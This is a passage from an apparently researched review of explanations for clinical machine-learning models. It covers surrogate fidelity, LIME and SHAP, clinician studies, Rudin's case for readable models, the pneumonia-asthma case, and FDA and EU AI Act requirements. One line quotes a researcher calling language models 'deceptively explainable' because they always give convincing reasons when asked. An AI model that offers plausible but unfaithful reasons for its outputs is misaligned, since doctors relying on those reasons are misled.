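where x_m is an altered copy of the patient's data, y_m is the network's dose for it, π_m is the copy's weight and α holds the coefficients. Each C_k is a penalty for breaking a medical rule, for example that a rise in blood glucose should not push the insulin dose down.

The first sum rewards fidelity and the second rewards plausibility. Adding the penalties can never improve the surrogate's fit to the network and may worsen it. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the unconstrained surrogate, this combination lowered the recommended dose. He et al. call that wrong, and in their constrained version the combination raises the dose. Lowering the dose is certainly wrong as medicine, but the network may have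 responded that way, in which case the correction hides a dangerous fault from the doctor.

Eight clinicians set doses for 40 past cases, and the researchers compared these with the doses chosen by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the network's dose and 0.89 with the dose and the explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with both. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

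The team also varied the quality of the explanation, which hardly any other study has done. For ten cases, they shuffled the contributions among the inputs without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. So clinicians respond to an explanation's content, and a bad one can do harm. But shuffling destroys both plausibility and fidelity, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered. The benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence.

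There is even less research on how LIME affects decisions. The imaging review describes a randomised comparison in which 118 non-experts saw LIME explanations, counterfactual images or a type of heat map. The counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these measures don't show whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

### Showing how the model did on similar cases

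An alternative is to tell users how reliable the model is for cases like the one they are judging. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with a random forest on a non-medical task. The 272 participants, recruited online, judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year.

The researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong, so the tree was a model of the forest's mistakes, not a surrogate. For each case, participants saw the forest's accuracy for the group of similar people to which the tree assigned that case. They did not see the tree itself, which had 517 nodes.

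The forest was wrong on eight of the 40 cases in the main task. The displayed confidence and local accuracy were appropriately low for four of those cases and misleadingly high for the other four.

| Display | Correct answers | Odds of following wrong advice that looked reliable | Odds of following wrong advice that looked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
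| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The odds are relative to seeing the prediction alone. Participants did significantly better than with no AI only when they saw either of the last two displays. With both displays, they also scored above the 80% they would have reached by accepting every prediction, so they were combining the forest's predictions with their own judgement.

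When the AI in this experiment was wrong but confident, showing its accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled the odds of following the wrong advice, compared with showing a bare prediction. Showing the model's confidence did more damage, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for physicians from the experiment and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable in this situation, but the results do not support that description.

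The idea still suits hospitals, because it depends on recorded outcomes and doesn't require anyone to interpret an explanation. Its main difficulty is finding enough similar patients. If a network was right for 20 of the last 25 such patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%. The uncertainty will be greatest for unusual patients, for whom a warning would be most useful.

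### What a test of fidelity would need

Most of these experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, or one format with another. None compares a more faithful surrogate with a less faithful one while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether raising a surrogate's R² from 0.80 to 0.95 would improve clinicians' decisions.

A direct test of whether fidelity affects clinicians' decisions would use one network and two surrogates that look equally plausible but differ in measured fidelity. This difference could affect care. For the example patient with all three findings, KernelSHAP's attributions imply a risk of 0.40 once the blood pressure is corrected, while a full tree surrogate gives the true 0.20. On a ward with an alert threshold of 0.22, only the KernelSHAP figure would suggest that the patient still needed close attention.

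To test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, researchers would have to include cases where the network is wrong and report the results for those cases separately. A faithful explanation should make clinicians more willing to accept correct predictions and less willing to accept wrong ones. These two effects could cancel out if researchers reported only how often clinicians agreed with the network across all cases.

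A trial comparing two surrogates would have to be large. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could estimate how heat maps changed the harm from a biased model only to within about 5 percentage points. The effects of two surrogates will probably differ by less than those of a heat map and no explanation. Halving the uncertainty with the same design would take about 1,800 clinicians, and the trial would still measure diagnoses made on paper rather than patient outcomes.

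## Whether to explain a network or use a model that can be read directly

Some researchers think hospitals should avoid models that need a surrogate to explain them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this. Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched its network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and that any other surrogate misdescribes the network for some patients. When the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, models that people can read directly often predict just as well as deep networks. Rudin therefore recommends readable models, such as short lists of rules, points scores and additive models, for high-stakes decisions.

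### If the surrogate were perfect

The claim about perfect surrogates holds for a global surrogate that people can read. One split on lactate, with a simple formula on each side, reproduces all eight of the example network's risks, so a ward could use it instead of the network. Gao, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning models for hospital readmission prediction*, report accurate and interpretable predictions from an extracted regression tree.

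An exact copy of a model can still be unreadable, like the huge single trees that reproduce whole random forests. A local surrogate also can't replace the network, even when it is exact. A very narrow LIME formula can match the network exactly around one patient, but the software has to run the network to fit the formula, and the next patient needs a new one.

### If the surrogate is sometimes wrong

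Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases. It is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust either the explanation or the original model.

A hospital can partly guard against a surrogate that misrepresents its network by running both models on every patient and hiding the explanation when their outputs differ. The TREPAN trees gave a different output from their networks for about 18 of 303 heart patients, and software could have flagged all of them. This check does not catch a surrogate that reaches the same output in a different way.

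Rudin's example of that problem is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may be related to race only through age and criminal history. If so, the race coefficient could result from the linear model's inability to fit curves. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

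A poor explanation doesn't mean that the network is untrustworthy, because a hospital can measure the network's accuracy on its own patients without any explanation.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for doctors to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

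Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide on admission might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

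The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct its asthma coefficient by hand.

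Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had a curve for each input and terms for ten pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. In the 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the old network had probably also learned to predict misleadingly low risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease.

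An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is not quite right, because patients with asthma are at higher risk than others if they stay at home. The records contain few patients with asthma who stayed at home, so the right value has to come from medical knowledge.

A good global surrogate could also have revealed the asthma effect in the networks. However, editing even a faithful surrogate does not change the network. A readable model, such as an additive model, makes the predictions that doctors receive, so editing it changes those predictions.

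### How well readable models predict from tables

Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
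| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.01. That is too large to rank the models, but there is no sign that the forest or the boosted trees predict better than the additive models. The readmission test set had 100,823 patients, enough to show that the additive model with pairwise terms matched the boosted trees and clearly beat logistic regression.

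The table contains no neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they performed about as well as the additive models. In the 2026 stroke study, logistic regressions and networks with one or two hidden layers also predicted about equally well. In the children's intensive care study in Los Angeles, however, the best network's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of logistic regression, although the test groups were small.

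Rudin argues that accurate readable models often exist because limited data can't single out one best model. Many different models then predict almost equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. This argument is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

Finding a model that can be read directly can take a lot of computation. For a list of rules or a tree, Rudin's objective is a mismatch plus a penalty for size, like a surrogate's, but the mismatch is with patients' actual outcomes instead of the network's predictions. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, each extra rule has to reduce the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so programs use mathematical bounds to rule out most of them.

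Reading a model can also help improve its data. In earlier work on New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. In the pneumonia model, an oddly shaped curve for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records contained no heart rates from 40 to 120. Staff had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero.

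But a readable model may still be too long for a doctor to read in full. The readmission model has over 4,000 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest terms, all for drugs such as steroids and chemotherapy, add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale. Going from the average risk of 9% to 93% requires an increase of about 4.9, so the six terms account for only about a third of it. A doctor who sees only those six gets an incomplete explanation, as with a short list of SHAP values, although here the rest of the calculation is available to check.

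### Images, signals and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy is weakest for images, signals and text. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for pictures and sound, where deep networks have made large gains. A decision tree that splits on single pixels would be neither accurate nor readable.

One workaround is to turn the raw data into named measurements first. The readmission model, for instance, used summaries of doctors' notes among its inputs. But if a deep network produces the measurements, someone still has to check how it does so.

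Another option is to build a readable part into the network itself. Rudin describes networks that learn prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. For a new image, the network measures how closely some part of it resembles each prototype, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x)$$

where s_j is the similarity to prototype j and w_j is its weight. This sum is the network's actual calculation, so it isn't a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

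Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a middle position based on deep networks with readable components. Grote describes these networks as having "moderate" interpretability, and regressions and decision trees as having "strong" interpretability. Where a deep network performs very well on a clinical task, Grote thinks a regression or decision tree is unlikely to replace it, but a network with readable components might.

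Grote's main example is a mammography network by Barnett and colleagues that classifies lesions as malignant or benign. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the image. To explain a diagnosis, the network highlights a region and compares it with lesion edges from its training images. Its AUROC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. As Grote notes, it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have performed, so the example can't show how much accuracy is lost by making the network readable.

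Prototypes also leave part of the network unexplained. A radiologist can see that the network rated two edges as similar, but deep layers compute that similarity, which might depend on contrast instead of shape. Grote acknowledges that the distinction between built-in and post hoc explanation is not sharp, and asks whether an attention map built into the last layers is any more faithful than one added on top of them.

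Evidence from some areas of imaging is limited. Brak and colleagues found that researchers analysing brain tumours on MRI had largely not explored models that can be read directly.

### Testing the model on patients first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam objected to explanations of single decisions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accepted that explanations can help people understand a system in general, but argued that users often can't tell whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense and so rely on intuition. MIT News gives a similar account.

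Misleading explanations can create unwarranted confidence in a model. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* summarises the argument as a warning against this and a call for hospitals to judge complex models mainly by prospective validation, which means testing them on new patients. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the researcher Hima Lakkaraju calls language models "deceptively explainable" because they always give a reason when asked and doctors find the reasons convincing.

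Grote discusses a related argument by the philosopher Alex John London. London argues that doctors use drugs that work even when nobody knows how, so a network that has passed proper trials should be acceptable too. Grote replies that a drug's effect usually carries over to other hospitals better than a network's accuracy does. One network outperformed eye specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs taken there impossible to grade. Explanations would not have fixed the lighting, so this example is a weak argument for them, though it is a good reason to validate a network at each hospital.

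The asthma case is a better argument for looking inside a model. The pneumonia networks would have passed validation on past records, because patients with asthma had in fact died less often. A trial that used a network to decide admissions could have exposed the fault, but only by sending some of those patients home. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy" and argue that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial. But researchers found the asthma pattern by reading a whole model, a practice Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to.

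Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations of single decisions work better for tabular data than for images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. If an explanation lists glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those inputs mean and can more easily judge whether the explanation is plausible, but that doesn't make it faithful. In the diabetes study, SHAP and LIME both highlighted familiar inputs but ranked different ones as most important.

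### What an imperfect approximation can still do

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a network's calculation. They argue that an approximation can still improve doctors' "functional understanding", increase the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions.

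Hatherley and colleagues use "functional understanding" to mean, roughly, being able to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits this defence of post hoc explanation, because it shows that SHAP values alone can be no better than guessing for predicting such changes. The defence is more convincing for a surrogate whose fidelity researchers have measured on changed inputs.

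Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the network's output alone. Radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. The study did not test surrogate models, and other trials have found little or no such benefit. Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may fail to reveal when a network relies on a misleading shortcut.

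Hatherley and colleagues compare explanations of networks with the explanations people give for their own decisions. Experts often describe their reasoning inaccurately, yet patients and colleagues rely on their explanations. But Hatherley and colleagues also describe a manager who rejects a proposal out of self-interest and blames the budget. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change the manager's decision. An unfaithful surrogate creates the same problem if it attributes a patient's high risk score to blood pressure when the network hardly uses blood pressure. The doctor may treat the patient's blood pressure and be surprised that the score stays high.

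To help doctors justify their decisions, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining the explanation with information about how the system was designed, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. They also think doctors who can predict how a system's outputs will change can better explain their AI-assisted reasoning to patients. Grote is sceptical about giving patients explanations of individual outputs, because he thinks interpreting charts and statistics is too much to ask of them. He would rather patients learn how the system works in general from their doctor or a consent form.

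### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Researchers can test some of these disputed questions, including how much accuracy a readable model loses on a given task and whether approximate explanations help doctors notice errors. To test the second, the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing doctors with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same.

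Other disputes come from different aims. Markus and colleagues distinguish three reasons for wanting an explanation: to check a model, to justify decisions to others, and to discover something new. Rudin mostly wants people to be able to find and fix faults, so a surrogate that hides a fault is unacceptable to her. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring give more weight to helping a doctor understand and justify a decision, which an approximation may do well enough. Ghassemi and colleagues give priority to proof that a system works for patients, which even a faithful explanation can't supply.

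Even people who care only about patients' outcomes may disagree about whether the more accurate model is better. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that a less accurate but readable model can sometimes lead to better outcomes because of how people use it. Suppose a network is right for 90 of 100 patients and a readable model for 88. If doctors correct four of the readable model's 12 errors and none of the network's ten, without overruling any correct answers, the readable model leads to 92 correct decisions and the network to 90. If they correct only one of the readable model's errors, it leads to 89, one fewer than the network.

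Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up, if any, by choosing a model its doctors can read.

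## What medical device rules and AI law require

Under US law, software can be exempt from medical device regulation if a health care professional can review the basis for its recommendations. EU law will require vendors of high-risk AI systems to give hospitals enough information to interpret the output. Neither law names LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method, or sets a minimum fidelity for explanations.

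### The US exemption for decision support

The exemption is law. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
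2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software that meets all four criteria can still lose the exemption if the health secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

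The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers tell professionals the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what results they got, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. For each patient, the output should include the relevant details and flag missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if the algorithm is secret.

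FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. In one of its examples, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the tool predicted events in the next 24 hours.

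According to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and left unclear which decisions count as time-critical. FDA's examples support this criticism. In one, a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure counts as time-critical, although FDA gives no time horizon.

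### Why image software falls outside

Image-analysis software fails the first criterion, whatever explanation comes with it. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so even a perfectly faithful LIME map could not exempt a network that analyses retinal photographs. FDA counts X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, pathology images and skin images as medical images. It also counts photographs taken for other reasons if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. A program that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exemption, because the report counts as medical information.

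The first criterion also excludes software that analyses patterns, which FDA interprets as repeated measurements of a signal. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern, but hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings do in one of FDA's examples. DeepCARS, which scores ward patients from repeated vital signs, would therefore probably be a device in the US.

### Would a SHAP chart or a LIME list be enough?

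Neither would be enough alone. The guidance does not mention feature attribution, but one example comes close to it. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. FDA considers it a device for three reasons:

- The software does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record.
- The doctor can't find out enough about the development and validation data, such as the mix of breast density and ethnicity.
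- The doctor can't see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

A SHAP chart or LIME list could fix the third problem and part of the first, but not the second, because an explanation of one patient's score doesn't describe the training data. Such an explanation may also fail to flag missing data, as happened with the attributions in the *ISeeU* study.

The examples that FDA accepts use other kinds of explanation. One tool matches the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline, and another identifies the clinical studies that best fit the patient. A third compares a lung patient's daily steps with those of similar patients and warns about days with missing data. A doctor can check any of these against information outside the software. A SHAP value describes only the model, and not every clinician knows what one is. FDA notes that some developers may need usability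 tests to learn whether their users can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

FDA sets no threshold for fidelity, but fidelity bears on the statute's requirement that the professional be able to review the basis for the recommendation, because an unfaithful surrogate shows a different basis. LIME's surrogates for the retinopathy model, for example, often reached a different decision from the model's, so it would be hard to argue that a list from them showed the basis for the model's decisions. This is an inference from the statute, and FDA has not adopted it. The framework by Lago and colleagues at FDA discusses fidelity, but it is a research paper and not guidance.

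The fourth criterion also assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely less on the software. The experiment with 63 clinicians casts doubt on this, because senior doctors followed the model's advice more closely when they also saw a SHAP plot.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is law, but most of its duties for medical AI do not apply yet. The strictest duties cover high-risk systems. A medical system can be high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also be high-risk under Annex III if it has a use listed there, such as emergency patient triage.

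The European Commission publishes the Act online, with separate pages for Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. An amendment in July 2026 did not change the wording of these articles.

**Article 13** requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That qualifier seems to allow a system with no explanation feature, provided that the hospital can still interpret the output.

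In its commentary *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute says explainability techniques help vendors comply with Article 13. That does not make the techniques compulsory or sufficient for compliance.

**Article 14** requires the vendor to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. Of everything in the four articles, this comes closest to requiring fidelity, because a clinician who relies on an unfaithful surrogate will misinterpret the score, but the article sets no test that the tools must pass.

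Article 86 gives the person affected by a hospital's decision, usually the patient, the right to ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the hospital bases the decision on an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover high-risk medical devices whose use is not in Annex III.

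The text requires an explanation of the hospital's decision, which differs from an explanation of the network's calculation. A hospital might meet this requirement by stating that a low score moved the patient down the queue and that a doctor then confirmed the order. Some commentators expect more. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, and Günther and colleagues claim that current local explanations would not meet the article's requirements.

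### The dates now in force

The July amendment to the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a patient can use the Article 86 right before then.

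A vendor that puts the first unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Act does not specify whether replacing one explanation display with another counts as a significant change. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect public hospitals.

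The Commission may also narrow the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to those products. It can't use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the patient's right under Article 86.

A separate draft law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would revise the medical device rules and the list in Annex I. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of that list where Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly. If legislators did the same for medical devices, most of the duties described here would depend on device law instead.

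### A hospital buys a sepsis network

Suppose a hospital buys a deep network that scores every ward patient hourly and sounds an alert when sepsis seems likely. The vendor fits a local surrogate to each score and displays the surrogate's five largest coefficients as the reasons for that score.

In the US, this network is a device. FDA gives almost the same example, an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and finds that it fails the third and fourth criteria for exemption. A better surrogate would not change that, because the alert supports an urgent decision. The disclosures FDA recommends for the fourth criterion are meant for software seeking the exemption, which this network can't get, and the guidance does not cover other device requirements. The hospital should therefore use the contract to require the information it wants.

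The disclosures would matter for a slower product, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis over the next year from a few separate test results. If it met the other three criteria, its vendor would have to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations. The vendor could then use the surrogate to supply the key variables, alongside the information about data and validation.

The table shows who would have to inform whom in the EU if the network is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

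| Who informs whom | What they disclose | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor to hospital | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, risks, oversight measures and any explanation features | Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital to vendor and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | Article 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital to patient | That it is using the system | Article 26, Annex III uses only | 2 December 2027 |
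| Hospital to patient, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86, Annex III uses only | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |

The last two rows probably don't apply to an ordinary ward alert, but they could if the vendor also sold the network for emergency triage. The July amendment gives no separate starting date for a system that is both a medical device and an Annex III system, so the hospital would be safer planning for the earlier of the two categories' dates.

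A hospital that buys the network in December 2026 can't yet rely on Article 13. If the network's design stays the same, the vendor may never have to make it comply, unless the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies.

The table omits the surrogate's fidelity because none of these articles mentions it, but there is a good argument that Article 13 covers it. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct and to describe the system's limitations. If the vendor presents the five reasons as the explanation of a score, their failure to match the network is a limitation the hospital needs to know about. A court or regulator might read the article more narrowly.

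A single fidelity figure could also mislead the hospital, because a surrogate can agree with the network on nearly all patients and still miss many of those the network flags. For those missed patients, the nurse would see reasons from a surrogate that would not have raised an alert. SHAP's totals always match the network's score, so that match can't test the explanation, and the hospital should ask for tests on changed inputs instead.

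The contract should require fidelity results for flagged patients, for women and men separately, and for scores near the threshold. It should also let the hospital run its own queries and require the vendor to repeat the tests whenever it updates the network, because the surrogate method may work less well on the new version. The vendor can't pass this responsibility to the makers of LIME or SHAP. The amended Act requires written agreements between vendors and their suppliers, but exempts suppliers who offer such tools to the public under an open-source licence.

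Once Article 26 applies, the hospital will have to assign competent staff to oversee the network and monitor how it works in practice. If nurses began dismissing correct alerts because the displayed reasons looked wrong, the hospital might have reason to consider the system a risk. It would then have to inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use, even if the network's scores were as accurate as promised.

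More specific rules could still come from the technical standards the EU is waiting for, or from the guidelines for AI in regulated products that the Commission must publish by 1 August 2027.
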